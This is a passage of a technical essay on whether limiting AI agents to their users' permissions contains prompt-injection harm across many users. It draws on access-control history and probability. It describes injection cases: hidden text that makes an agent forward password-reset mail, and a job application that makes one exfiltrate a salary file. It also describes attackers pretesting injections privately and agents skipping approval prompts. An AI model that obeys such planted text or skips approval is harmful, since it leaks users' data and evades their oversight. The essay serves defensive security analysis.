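# Limiting AI agents to their users' permissions: does it contain harm when many users can be attacked?

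## How agents come to act with a user's permissions

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a mail search, a database query or a web browser, to carry out a task for someone. It needs access to that person's data to be useful, and many companies give it exactly the access that person has. An agent limited in this way is user-scoped, and the person who called on it is its invoking user. Outsiders can sometimes take control of an agent through the text it reads. User-scoping limits what they can take from one person, but whether it also limits what they can collect from thousands of people is a separate question.

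Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the week's mail. The assistant's software sends the model the request and a list of tools for searching the mailbox, opening a message and sending a message. The model calls the search tool. A connector, the software that links the agent to the mail service, runs the search and returns forty messages, and the model reads them all before writing the summary. One message came from outside the company. Below an ordinary question about an invoice, it contains instructions in white text on a white background for whoever summarises the mailbox to find all messages about password resets and forward them to an outside address. If the model treats these instructions as part of its task, it searches again, forwards what it finds, and then delivers a good summary of the week's mail.

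This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. The outside address is a sink, a destination to which an agent can send data. In conventional software, the programmer fixes the order of steps in code and keeps that code separate from untrusted data. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent instead works out its steps as it goes, from text that contains both the user's instructions and the results of earlier steps. This mixing of instructions and data makes agents vulnerable to prompt injection, and Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, call it unavoidable. A mailbox is therefore both a resource the agent needs permission to read and a place where strangers can leave instructions for it.

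A retrieved message may properly influence what the agent does, for example by supplying a date or a figure for a report. On Zhou and Zhang's account, it cannot grant authority, but a model does not reliably distinguish influence from authority. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, conclude that a model's choice to call a tool should count as a proposal, which another part of the system has to allow or refuse. That part needs a rule about what to allow.

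### Least privilege

The classic statement of such a rule is the principle of least privilege, one of the design principles for multi-user computers that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. They argued that limiting privileges reduces the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to check when somebody suspects misuse. They compared the principle to the military rule of "need-to-know".

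User scoping fits that standard fairly loosely. Summarising a week of mail requires permission to read that week's mail, but the employee's own permissions probably cover ten years of it, along with the right to send and delete messages and open shared files. A task-scoped agent, which holds only the permissions its present task needs, comes closer to what Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, but it is harder to build. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent often cannot know what it will need until it has seen some intermediate results, and that two plans for reaching the same goal may call for different permissions. User scoping has the practical advantage that the invoking user's permissions are already defined.

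### A shared account or the user's own access

There are two common ways to connect an agent to a company's systems. The simpler one is a shared account, where the agent uses a single set of credentials for everyone. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "protection group" for an identity that several individuals use. Because the system ties accountability to the identity, the account's log shows that the agent opened a file but not which user it was acting for.

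Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, lets an agent use the credentials of either the person who built it (the maker) or the person using it. If the maker connects a tool with their own credentials, everyone who uses the agent works through the maker's account. Microsoft warns that a user might then retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits. If each user signs in instead, the agent acts under that user's identity. Both options are on by default. An administrator can forbid maker credentials in an environment, and every agent there will then ask its users to sign in.

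After that switch, agents that run on a schedule or in the background stop working, because nobody is there to sign in. This helps to explain why shared accounts persist. To work overnight, an agent needs stored credentials, which must be either a shared account's or the users' own.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, is a widely used example of user scoping. Microsoft states that Copilot reaches only data that the individual user may access under the organisation's existing access rules. Permission to view is enough, so Copilot may draw on any mail, chats, documents or other content that the employee could open.

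### The OAuth grant, step by step

Agents outside a company's own software mostly get a user's access through OAuth, a standard that predates them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes how users shared their passwords with other services, a practice OAuth was meant to end. For example, someone who wanted a printing service to fetch photos from a photo-sharing site gave the printing service their password for the site. The printing service kept the password, usually in readable form, and could do anything the user could. The user could revoke one service's access only by changing the password, which also revoked access for every other service that had it. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a credential that grants a limited set of permissions, called its scope, for a limited time.

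Many agents now obtain their tokens under the Model Context Protocol, a common set of rules for linking agents to applications. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the monthly downloads of its software kits at more than 400 million, four times the figure at the start of the year. Authorization is optional in the protocol. Where a connector does use it over the web, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lays down a sequence that, in the employee's case, runs roughly like this:

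1. The connector asks the mail service for messages without presenting a token. The service refuses, and its reply points to an authorization server and can list the scopes that the request needs.
2. The connector opens the employee's browser at the authorization server. The employee signs in there, so the assistant never handles the password, and a consent screen shows which application is asking and for what.
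3. The employee clicks "Allow". The authorization server sends the browser back with a code, and the connector exchanges the code for an access token. It may also receive a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that obtains new access tokens.
4. The connector attaches the access token to every request. The mail service checks that the token is valid and meant for this service, and answers if the scope covers the request.
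5. When the access token expires, the connector sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new one. The employee does not have to be there.

Access tokens are deliberately short-lived, typically lasting fifteen minutes to an hour according to the software vendor Arcade. Refresh tokens let a connector get new ones without making the user sign in each time. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, notes that agents' tasks may run for a long time across several systems and need further permissions along the way. Long tasks are another reason to use refresh tokens, and the protocol handles requests for further permissions with a "step-up" procedure. If a request fails because the connector lacks permission, the connector asks the authorization server for the new scopes together with all the scopes it requested before. This keeps the user from losing access that another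 task depends on, but it also means that a connector's permissions tend to grow.

The scope on the consent screen restricts the application, separately from the employee's own permissions, as *Overlaying Governance* (2026) explains. The agent can access only what both allow, so a scope for reading files opens only the files that this employee may read. Within those limits, the restriction is coarse. According to *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a scope covers a kind of operation but not the particulars that the user's task implies. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about permission to send mail, which records neither the recipient nor the purpose. In the employee's case, one token with permission to read and send was enough for everything the agent did, including the forwarding, without exceeding its scope.

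### Where the tokens stay and what the service receives

A connector with many users holds many tokens. Arcade advises developers to store an encrypted access token and refresh token for each user and each issuing server. The Model Context Protocol requires connectors to keep refresh tokens confidential in storage and in transit. A token store is where a provider keeps the tokens of many users or customers. Not every product needs its own token store. Microsoft says that Copilot Studio, for example, stores no credentials and prompts users again whenever their access tokens expire.

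The care is necessary because most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, without a password. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is that designers should minimize mechanisms that several users share and all depend on, because information could pass between users through each one. The token store is one such mechanism, since it holds the employees' credentials together even though user scoping separates the employees at the mail service.

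When the agent calls the mail service, its request carries a valid token for the employee's account. The request doesn't show whether the employee's question or the stranger's paragraph prompted it. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth, applied to agents without changes, leaves two poor options. The agent can replay the user's token and so impersonate the user, or it can carry a broad, fixed key. Either way, the service can no longer hold the right party to account. Some personal agents skip OAuth and sign in through a browser with saved passwords. According to The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), this looks to the application like the employee logging in.

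Some products ask the user to approve a call the model proposes before it is made. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they asked for approval inconsistently. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that fell under a permission setting. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail without asking. Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, even under a setting called "Needs approval", because it inferred consent from the request. Asking too often also causes problems, because people who face too many prompts tend to grant more than they should. An approval prompt can stop a bad call, but it doesn't reduce the permissions of the token used to make the call.

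### The case for user scoping

Supporters of user scoping assume that nobody can make a model fully trustworthy, and they design systems accordingly. *AI Agents Security*, a blog post for software developers, gives the example of an online shop whose agent can read the current customer's invoices and the product catalogue. The agent can also add items to the basket, through the same interface and checks that apply to the customer. If the customer persuades the agent to fetch a neighbour's past orders, the attempt returns nothing because the agent has no access to them. The shop does not have to prevent customers from manipulating the model, since the agent can do no damage that the customer could not do alone.

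There is a strong argument for limiting an agent to its user's permissions. If the underlying permissions are right, the agent can never show users what they may not see. If someone hijacks the agent, the loss is limited to what that one user can access. A shared account provides neither protection. Both protections rely on ordinary access checks, which do not depend on how the model interprets text.

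Readers of the post objected that its example involves a customer who misbehaves, so the harm falls on the person responsible. A product review written by someone else can also hijack the agent, and then the harm falls on a customer who did nothing wrong, much as it does on the employee with the poisoned invoice message. Security researchers call a program tricked in this way a confused deputy. The post's author largely accepted the objection but distinguished user risk from system risk. When a grandmother buys gift cards for a fraudster, she has a serious problem but the bank does not, whereas a bank teller who falls for the same call puts the bank at risk. One reader answered that some users are like tellers, because an agent working for a personnel department or for a developer with access to live systems inherits extensive permissions.

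### One session or all of them

The reply about the grandmother considers only one victim. Per-session containment means that a hijacked agent gives an attacker no more than its user could reach from their account, including anything unlocked by passwords and keys stored there. Population-wide containment also limits what one attacker can gather from all sessions together. A company with 5,000 employees could have full per-session containment without population-wide containment. An attacker could then go through all 5,000 accounts while each agent stayed inside its own user's account and passed every access check.

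Designers of agent permission systems have mostly focused on protecting a single session. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems and found that most of those that specify a threat are built to keep one misled agent on its task. Harvesting means collecting data from many users by exploiting each user's access separately. It calls for a different defence because each theft can look like normal use.

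An attacker can exploit many users' permissions by placing one poisoned text, such as a shared document or a mass mailing, where those users' agents will read it. Attackers can also break into a token store, as thieves have already done, and take users' credentials directly, without having to fool a model. A malicious connector gets a token from each user who clicks "Allow", so it doesn't require a break-in.

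## What the confused deputy problem says about user scoping

User scoping rests on an idea about whose authority a program should use, and computer scientists were debating it decades before language models. The debate began when a compiler destroyed a company's billing records, and it has since produced definitions and proofs that show fairly precisely what user scoping can prevent.

### The compiler and the billing file

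Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a story from about 1977 that he calls "nearly true". Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. It was in a directory called SYSX. Customers could have the compiler write debugging output to a file they named. Tymshare's staff had also made it collect statistics on how customers used the programming language and write them to STAT, a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

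The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The compiler requested write access to BILL, and the operating system granted it because the compiler had its licence. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

No permission check failed, because the compiler had permission to write to BILL. That permission was enough to open the file, even though the customer did not have it.

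Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. Blocking the compiler from writing outside the customer's directory would not work, since customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Blocking output to SYSX would not work either, because the directory's name did not exist when programmers wrote that code, and somebody with proper access might want output there. Blocking BILL by name would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff granted the licence. Changing the operating system's rules was no easier, because every new permission opened holes in secure programs and every new restriction broke working ones. The rule for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

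Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources but could not tell the operating system which one it was using. It was meant to use the licence for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output. Tymshare added a command that let a program "switch hats" between the two, so that a request to open BILL under the customer's authority would correctly fail. But some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and things other than files also needed protection.

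### Capabilities and their limits

Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT. A customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. Customers have no capability for BILL, so they could not give the compiler one.

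Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), call this property "no designation without authority". Most systems instead keep a list of permitted users for each file. Anyone can name a file in such a system, but permission to open it is granted separately, so one party can name a file that is then opened with another party's permission. Miller and colleagues point out that the problem can persist even with capabilities. They compare capabilities to keys, and note that a program that tries every key it holds until the door opens can still do a stranger's bidding.

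Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved that this reservation was correct in *On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks*. They count a program as safe if, for every resource an attacker wants to change, either the attacker cannot affect its final content or the attacker could have written that content directly. Capabilities meet this standard when the attack depends on choosing which file the deputy writes to, as at Tymshare, but not when the deputy already holds the right reference and the attacker only supplies the value. For example, a web server might copy a visitor's text into a protected database without the visitor ever having to name the database. In another of their examples, the attacker controls only a single bit, which determines whether the deputy writes 41 or 42 to a protected location.

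Rajani and colleagues also worked out that, to stop every attack, capabilities would have to prevent privileged code from ever holding a reference to anything the attacker wants to change but cannot write to directly. They concede that a programming language with this restriction is useless for almost all practical purposes.

In a July 2026 mailing-list thread titled *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) asked whether anyone had proved that confused deputies are impossible in a capability system. William Leslie answered that they are easy to write, because a deputy can put all its capabilities in a map and let the client choose one. Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, replied that a deputy is safe if it identifies resources only by capabilities, but called this "such a severe restriction" that many normal deputies would not meet it. He expects most of those to be safe anyway,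 though without a proof.

An agent with a search tool is much like Leslie's map. The agent can find anything its user can open, and the text it reads helps determine what it looks for. Replacing the user's token with a set of capabilities would therefore change little if the set still covered everything the user can reach and the model still chose which ones to use.

### One salary file, two attacks

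Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal version of the problem for agents. Let R be the list of permitted pairs, so that (user, file) is in R if the user may access the file. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a resource for a user and two conditions hold:

- (user, resource) is not in R
- (agent, resource) is in R

Their example is a personnel database. A warehouse supervisor who has no permission to open the salary file asks the company's assistant for everyone's salary. The assistant works through a shared account, which can open the file because the assistant also does administrative jobs for the personnel department. This account plays the same role as the compiler's licence. The assistant runs the query, the database allows it because the shared account has permission, and the supervisor gets the salaries.

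If the assistant instead has only the supervisor's own access, the database refuses the query and any others of this kind. An agent whose permissions are always a subset of its invoking user's cannot access any resource that the user cannot, so user scoping removes the attack by construction.

Gallo (2026) argues in *Proof-of-Continuity* that a system cannot let programs hold authority of their own alongside the user's, decide requests only by looking at what authority a program holds, and still be safe from confused deputies. User scoping gets this guarantee by giving up the first property, which Gallo considers impractical because services often need privileges of their own. With only the customer's permissions, for example, Tymshare's compiler could not have overwritten BILL, but it could not have recorded its statistics either.

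The guarantee must also hold whenever one agent passes a request to another. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and a message in the inbox contains a request for a payment. The agent passes that request to a finance agent without passing on the restriction to reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an agent that lacks a permission asks another agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. Gallo proposes that each step carry only authority that the previous step had. A request that began with permission only to read invoices could then never end in a payment.

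The salary file is still exposed to a different attack. A payroll officer, who is allowed to open the file, asks the assistant to summarise the applications for a vacancy. One application contains hidden instructions to fetch the salary file and send it to an outside address. The assistant is user-scoped, so it queries the database with the officer's token. The officer has permission to read the file, so the database returns it. The assistant then sends it to the outside address using the officer's email access.

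Neither step meets the formal condition, because the officer is allowed to open the file and send mail. With the applicant in the user's place, however, both conditions hold: (applicant, salary file) is not in R, (agent, salary file) is in R, and the agent opens the file because of what the applicant wrote. The applicant, an outsider, is thus borrowing the officer's permissions.

In an escalation attack, a user acts with the agent's greater authority, while in a hijacking attack, the writer of some text acts with the user's authority. User scoping rules out escalation but still allows hijacking within the user's permissions.

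Papers disagree on whether "confused deputy" means escalation or hijacking. Siu and colleagues reserve the term for escalation and classify hijacking as indirect prompt injection. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses it for hijacking, where the agent has the authority it uses but nobody intended that use. *Silent Egress* (2026) also applies it to hijacking, but notes that what is unclear there is what the person the agent serves intended, whereas in the traditional case it is unclear whom the deputy serves. A vendor's claim that user scoping prevents confused deputy attacks can therefore be true under one definition and false under another.

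Siu and colleagues count an action as the result of indirect prompt injection only if an unauthenticated source causes it and it does not serve the user's objective. They require both conditions because retrieved text can properly influence an agent. If a user asks for help with a recipe from a website, following the recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F meets only the first condition. The researchers assume an ideal function that returns 1 if an action serves the objective and 0 if it does not, and they accept that real systems can only approximate it. A list of permissions doesn't specify which actions serve the user's objective.

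### Intersecting the user's and the agent's permissions

One possible fix is to allow an action only if both the user and the agent have permission for it, which is roughly how OAuth scopes work. In the payroll officer example, whether this stops the attack depends on how narrow the agent's own permissions are. An assistant that may read only job applications and calendars couldn't open the salary file, so the attack would fail. But an assistant that helps with payroll needs access to that file, as the officer does, so the rule would not block the attack.

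This calculation does not include the applicant's permissions. *Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) found the same omission in stack inspection, a form of the intersection rule that Java and Microsoft's .NET used. A running program keeps a stack of the procedures that have started and not yet finished. When one of them attempts a sensitive operation, stack inspection allows it only if all the code on the stack has permission. If an untrusted applet calls a trusted library to delete a file, the deletion fails because the applet is on the stack and has no permission to delete files.

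Untrusted code can cause harm even after it finishes running. In one of Abadi and Fournet's examples, a trusted program asks an untrusted plug-in for the name of a temporary file to delete, and the plug-in returns the name of a password file. By the time the program attempts the deletion, the plug-in has left the stack and only trusted code remains, so the program deletes the password file. A job application affects an agent in a similar way. After the tool call that fetched it ends, the application's text stays in the model's context and can influence every later call.

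### Counting everyone whose text the agent has read

Abadi and Fournet proposed history-based access control, which takes account of all the code that has run, including code that has finished. A program starts with certain rights. Each time a piece of code runs, the system keeps only the current rights that the code also has, and it does not restore the others when the code finishes. For example, if a plug-in has no right to delete the password file, a program that runs the plug-in loses that right too, and its later attempt to delete the file fails.

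Their rule tracks code and ignores data. They describe it as a pragmatic approximation to information-flow control, a stricter family of methods that follows the data as well. For agents the distinction mostly disappears, because any text the model reads may work as an instruction. Applied to agents, the rule has to treat the author of each text as though that person had supplied code:

*current rights = the user's rights ∩ the agent's rights ∩ the rights of the author of every text read so far*

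The symbol ∩ means only rights common to all the sets remain. The payroll officer's assistant can read the salary file until it opens the malicious application. After that, it has only the rights that the applicant also has. The applicant has no rights in the personnel database, so the attempt to fetch the salaries fails.

Under this rule, no author can make the agent use a permission that the author lacks, whatever the text contains and however the model responds to it. When the agent reads an author's text, the intersection loses every permission that author lacks, so any action that needs one fails. The agent also cannot exceed the user's own rights, because they are part of the intersection.

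Rajani and colleagues prove a related result for small programs. They label each value by the least trusted source that influenced it, including influence on which branch of the program runs, and they block writes of low-trust values to high-trust locations. This stops every confused deputy attack, as they define it, without the restrictions that capabilities needed. Their definition covers writing, which caused the damage at Tymshare, but not reading.

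To be sound for an agent, the rule also needs a system that knows who wrote each text and checks every action. Even then, it protects only authority that the agent uses after reading a text. If the assistant had opened the salary file before the application, the figures would already be in the model's context. The rule would still permit a request to a public web address, since anyone may send one, and that request could contain the figures.

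The rule severely limits what the agent can do. The author of a public web page usually has no permissions inside the company, so an agent that has read the page can do only what any member of the public could do. It could fetch more public pages, but it could not check the officer's calendar for an interview slot or save a summary in the officer's folder. In the job example, the assistant would lose access to the other applications after reading the first one, because the first applicant has no right to see the other applicants' files.

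Ordinary software had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In *Beyond Stack Inspection* (2007), Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann give the example of a program that calls an untrusted component to print a startup message, after which the program tries to open a file it is allowed to open. History-based access control stops the program from opening the file, although the component had no influence on that step. If the programmer swaps the two steps, the program runs. Pistoia and colleagues proposed checking only the code that influenced the sensitive action, and proved that this keeps untrusted code from affecting results that pass the check.

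That refinement would let agents keep their rights if a system could tell which texts influenced which action. Siu and colleagues define a function that does this, which they call instruction attribution, as another ideal. In practice, a system would have to infer the influence from the workings of a neural network. If it can't do so reliably, the only safe assumption is that everything in the model's context influenced everything it does next, so the agent loses its rights again.

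In Abadi and Fournet's design, trusted code can run an untrusted component, check the result and then explicitly restore the rights it had before. In one example, the program expects a whole number, rejects negative ones and then restores its rights. A programmer can write that check in one line, but there is no comparable check for a page of free text, where the harmful part may be an ordinary sentence.

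Restricting a source to a narrow format is not enough either. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow in which a source may answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a draft is approved for external release. A "yes" carries little information, but it can cause a confidential document to leave the company. The answer should count only if whoever gave it had the authority to approve the release.

### What the theory proves about user scoping

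If a company implements user scoping completely, each session accesses only resources that its invoking user may access. *AC4A* (2026), which presents an access control system for agents, compares agents with older software: access control alone never stopped phishing, but nobody can imagine a secure system without it.

The guarantee does not cover what the agent uses a permission for. A request for the salary file carries the same token whether the payroll officer or a job application caused it, and Gallo proves that any rule based only on the permission must allow both requests or refuse both. To treat them differently, a system needs information about what caused each request.

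Knowing the cause is still not enough if the original request carried too much authority. Gallo's own rule records the whole chain of steps, and it would block the theft if the officer's request carried only permission to summarise the applications. But under user scoping the request carries all of the officer's permissions, so opening the salary file would be a valid step in the chain.

User scoping also sets no rule for where a particular piece of data may go. Zhou and Zhang note that access to a document does not necessarily include authority to send it elsewhere. Siu and colleagues add a condition called data isolation, under which the system checks each source of information in a tool call against each destination. User scoping has no such condition, so a permission check on a file cannot stop its contents from leaking through a destination that the user may write to.

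The guarantee also does not cover the number of sessions. Siu and colleagues judge one action at a time, in the context of one agent's work. In Gallo's model, each request starts a separate chain with its own starting authority, and the rule compares steps only within a chain. Neither addresses containment across a population of users. If the same hidden text hijacks the assistants of n employees, each session stays within its own employee's permissions, but the attacker may collect anything in the union of those permissions, and user scoping does not limit n.

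## How many limited accesses add up: counting, inference and found credentials

If one hidden text can hijack the assistants of many employees, the attacker's gain depends on how the company has spread its data across their accounts. Several people can usually open the same file, so each extra hijacked assistant is another chance to get it. Two employees may each have access to harmless information that, when combined, reveals a fact neither is permitted to know. Mailboxes and shared folders also contain passwords, some of them for systems that the mailbox's owner has no permission to use.

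### Counting the chances

Suppose an attacker sends one poisoned message to 1,000 employees, all with user-scoped assistants. Each assistant follows the message with probability p, and an assistant that follows it sends out everything its user can read. A file that k of these employees can read stays safe only if all k hijacks fail. If the hijacks succeed or fail independently, that happens with probability (1 − p)^k, so the file leaks with probability

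*1 − (1 − p)^k*

The table gives the result for a p of 1%, and for assistants that are ten times harder to hijack.

| Item | Employees who can read it (k) | Leaks if p = 1% | Leaks if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private mailbox | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Team file | 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Department file | 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| Company-wide file | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Both values of p are illustrations, and real rates vary widely. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, cites adaptive attacks that succeeded half the time against eight defences. If hijacked assistants return only part of what their users can read, p has to be the chance that an assistant both follows the message and returns the file, which is lower than the chance that it follows the message.

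While kp is small, the chance of a leak is close to kp, so ten times as many readers means nearly ten times the risk. The growth slows later only because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. When p is 1%, a file with 69 readers has about a 50% chance of leaking.

The attacker also collects an average of ten private mailboxes, because each of the 1,000 attempts has a 1% chance of success. About 96% of such campaigns collect between 4 and 16. The attacker cannot choose which attempts succeed, so the chance of getting a particular mailbox, such as the finance director's, is only 1%. The chance that every attempt fails is about 1 in 23,000.

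With a shared account, every session can open everything, regardless of which employees may read it. A single success among the 1,000 attempts therefore exposes all 1,000 mailboxes, and at least one success is over 99.9% likely. User scoping greatly reduces the exposure of mailboxes, but the company-wide file is equally likely to leak under either arrangement.

Attackers can also try again. If they send a new message every week for a year, and each message has an independent 1% chance of making a given private mailbox leak, that mailbox has a 41% chance of leaking during the year, and the company can expect about 400 mailboxes to leak.

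### When hijacks succeed together

Attacks on different employees' assistants probably don't succeed or fail independently. The assistants run the same model and read the same text, so wording that hijacks one is likely to hijack others. Some things still differ between sessions, such as the user's request, the other messages in the mailbox and the randomness in how a model generates text. Chhabra and colleagues describe an attack on web-browsing agents in which a single piece of malicious text collected login credentials from many platforms. This is only indirect evidence of how one text would work across many users.

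In the extreme case, all the assistants respond identically, so the message has a 1% chance of hijacking all 1,000 and a 99% chance of hijacking none. The average is still ten mailboxes, because linking the events doesn't change the average total, but no single campaign would produce that result.

A case in between may be more realistic. Suppose one text in ten works at all, and a working text hijacks each assistant independently with probability 10%, so each assistant's overall risk is again 1%.

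| | Independent hijacks | One text in ten works | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private mailbox leaks | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Team file leaks | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Department file leaks | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| Company-wide file leaks | over 99.9% | 10% | 1% |
| Mailboxes lost on average | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mailboxes lost in a campaign that works | about 10 | about 100 | 1,000 |

Correlation therefore protects widely shared files in most campaigns, but makes the loss much larger in the few that succeed. A company that could survive losing ten mailboxes in every campaign might not survive losing all its mailboxes once.

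The 1% in the last column understates the risk, though, because it applies to a text the attacker hasn't tested. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial assistant and test texts on it in private. If the attacker's copy behaves exactly like the victims', a text that works on the copy works on everyone. With 100 different texts, each with an independent 1% chance of working, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding one that works. With 300, the chance is 95%. The attacker then sends the employees only the text that works. This testing is worthwhile because the assistants' hijacks are correlated. If they were independent, a test on one assistant would reveal little about the others.

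### Facts that follow from other facts

Counting applies to items that at least one of the attacked users may read. An attacker can also infer items that none of them may read, a problem that database researchers have studied since the 1970s. Aggregation arises when an organisation classifies a collection of items more highly than each item separately. *NCSC Technical Report*, a survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, takes this definition from a 1989 paper by Teresa Lunt.

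The traditional example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified even though its individual entries are not. Ashby and colleagues point out that it is unclear what such a rule protects. It could protect the size of the agency, the strength of a particular department or the names of people with special skills, and each would call for a different limit on how many entries somebody may see. Their example of a communications network is clearer. Knowing about one broken circuit is harmless, but somebody who knows about every broken circuit may be able to find the one remaining link on which the network depends.

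Ashby and colleagues distinguish large collections of similar items from data association, where the connection between two different kinds of item is sensitive. A list of employees and a list of salaries without names may both be public within a company, while the list that matches them is confidential. Designers can protect the match by storing it separately and restricting access to it. Ashby and colleagues found no effective mechanism to protect large collections of similar items, and they report that some researchers considered rules about such collections fundamentally unsound.

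Arithmetic can also reveal a single confidential value. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) studies databases that answer questions about groups while keeping individual records secret. Its example database covers 12 employees of a fictional university college, where Dodd is the only female computer science professor. A questioner who knows this can ask for the total of all salaries, which is $194,000, and the total for everyone except female computer science professors, which is $179,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

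One defence is to refuse questions about very small groups. The database must then also refuse questions about very large ones, because subtracting a large group's total from the overall total gives the total for the small group left over. Even if the database answers only when a group has between 2 and 10 members, a questioner can ask for the total of the five women, $90,000, and the total of the four women who are not computer science professors, $75,000. Both questions are allowed, and the difference is again $15,000. A tracker is a description, like that of the four women, that lets a questioner calculate a forbidden answer from permitted ones.

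That tracker depends on knowing something about Dodd. Denning and colleagues also found a general kind that works for any question the database refuses to answer. In this database, the description "men" will do, because it covers 7 of the 12 people and so leaves reasonably large groups on both sides:

1. The total for all men and any female computer science professor is $119,000.
2. The total for all women and any female computer science professor is $90,000.
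3. The two totals add up to $209,000. Dodd is in both of them and everyone else is in exactly one, so subtracting the $194,000 total for the whole college leaves Dodd's $15,000.

They proved that almost all databases of this kind have a general tracker, and that one is usually easy to find. They concluded that strict limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics and still not protect individual records.

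Every question in these examples passes the database's rule, but the combined answers cause a leak. *Secure Databases* (1979) explains that ordinary access controls miss such leaks because they don't take into account what the data means and keep no record of what has already been given out. User scoping relies on the same kind of check.

### A salary split between two users

An attacker can get the two answers from different users' agents. Suppose a department head is allowed to see the total of the department's ten salaries (600,000), and a project manager is allowed to see the total for the nine members who work on a project (545,000). Neither is allowed to see an individual salary. An attacker who hijacks both their agents can subtract one total from the other and learn that the tenth person earns 55,000.

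The attacker needs to know who the tenth person is and that both totals cover the same period. Denning and colleagues similarly assumed that nobody updates the database during the attack. Their first kind of tracker can also fail if the questioner knows only that Dodd is a woman in the computer science department, because the department has two women. Here, a project's staff list and the dates on the two reports would probably be enough, and the managers' mailboxes are likely to contain both.

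If hijacks are independent and p is 1%, the attacker has a 0.01% chance per campaign of getting both totals. If 100 people can see the first total and another 100 can see the second, the chance rises to 40%. In the all-or-nothing case, the chance is 1% no matter how few people can see each total.

Correlation therefore matters most for facts that a company has split between a few people, because splitting protects a secret only to the extent that the holders' assistants can fail independently. Suppose an attacker needs five pieces to reconstruct a secret, each held by a different employee, and each employee's assistant has a 1% chance of being hijacked in a campaign. The attacker would collect all five pieces once in ten billion campaigns if the hijacks were independent, but once in a hundred if the assistants were always hijacked together.

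For some purposes, the attacker needs only a few of the pieces. Suppose each of 1,000 salespeople can see only their own sales, and the company's total is confidential until it publishes its results. Ten hijacked mailboxes give the attacker a random sample of ten salespeople. If individual sales typically differ from the average by 30%, an estimate of the total based on those ten will typically be off by about 9.5%. That may be accurate enough to help someone trade the company's shares.

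### A wall around each person

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised a rule that takes account of what people have already seen. The rule comes from financial firms, whose analysts advise many companies. An analyst who has inside knowledge of one oil company must not advise its competitor. The model gives each company its own dataset and groups competing companies into a conflict-of-interest class. A new analyst may open any dataset. After that, the analyst may open a file only if it belongs to a company whose files they have already opened, or to a class from which they have opened nothing.

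An analyst who opens Oil Company A's files can therefore still open a bank's files but not Oil Company B's. The restriction is reversed for an analyst who started with Oil Company B. To enforce the rule, the system keeps a table of which files each person has opened.

Information can also leak through writing. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's plans into the bank's files, the second analyst, who also has access to Oil Company B, can read them there. Brewer and Nash prevent this by letting an analyst write to a company's files only if the analyst cannot read confidential information about any other company. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that this rule lets each person write to only one object, and only early in the system's life, and proposed adding further walls as information moves.

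The Chinese Wall would block the salary attack if one person asked for both totals and the company had put those totals in the same conflict class. It would not block an attacker who hijacks two people's assistants and requests one total through each, because each person's row in the table would show only one permitted access.

Brewer and Nash anticipated a smaller version of this problem. They warned that the history must belong to a human being, because if the system kept a separate history for each program, a user could open both oil companies' files by using two programs. For the same reason, all of an employee's agents should share that employee's history. But the table has one row per employee, so it doesn't combine the accesses of an attacker who works through many employees.

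The firm cannot solve this by treating all its analysts as one person, because the first access to Oil Company A's files would then close Oil Company B's files to the whole firm. Brewer and Nash prove that if a conflict class contains five companies, the firm needs at least five analysts for every file to have someone who can open it. The wall gives competing secrets to different people, so anyone who can act through enough of those people can collect all the secrets.

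### The aggregation problem for agents

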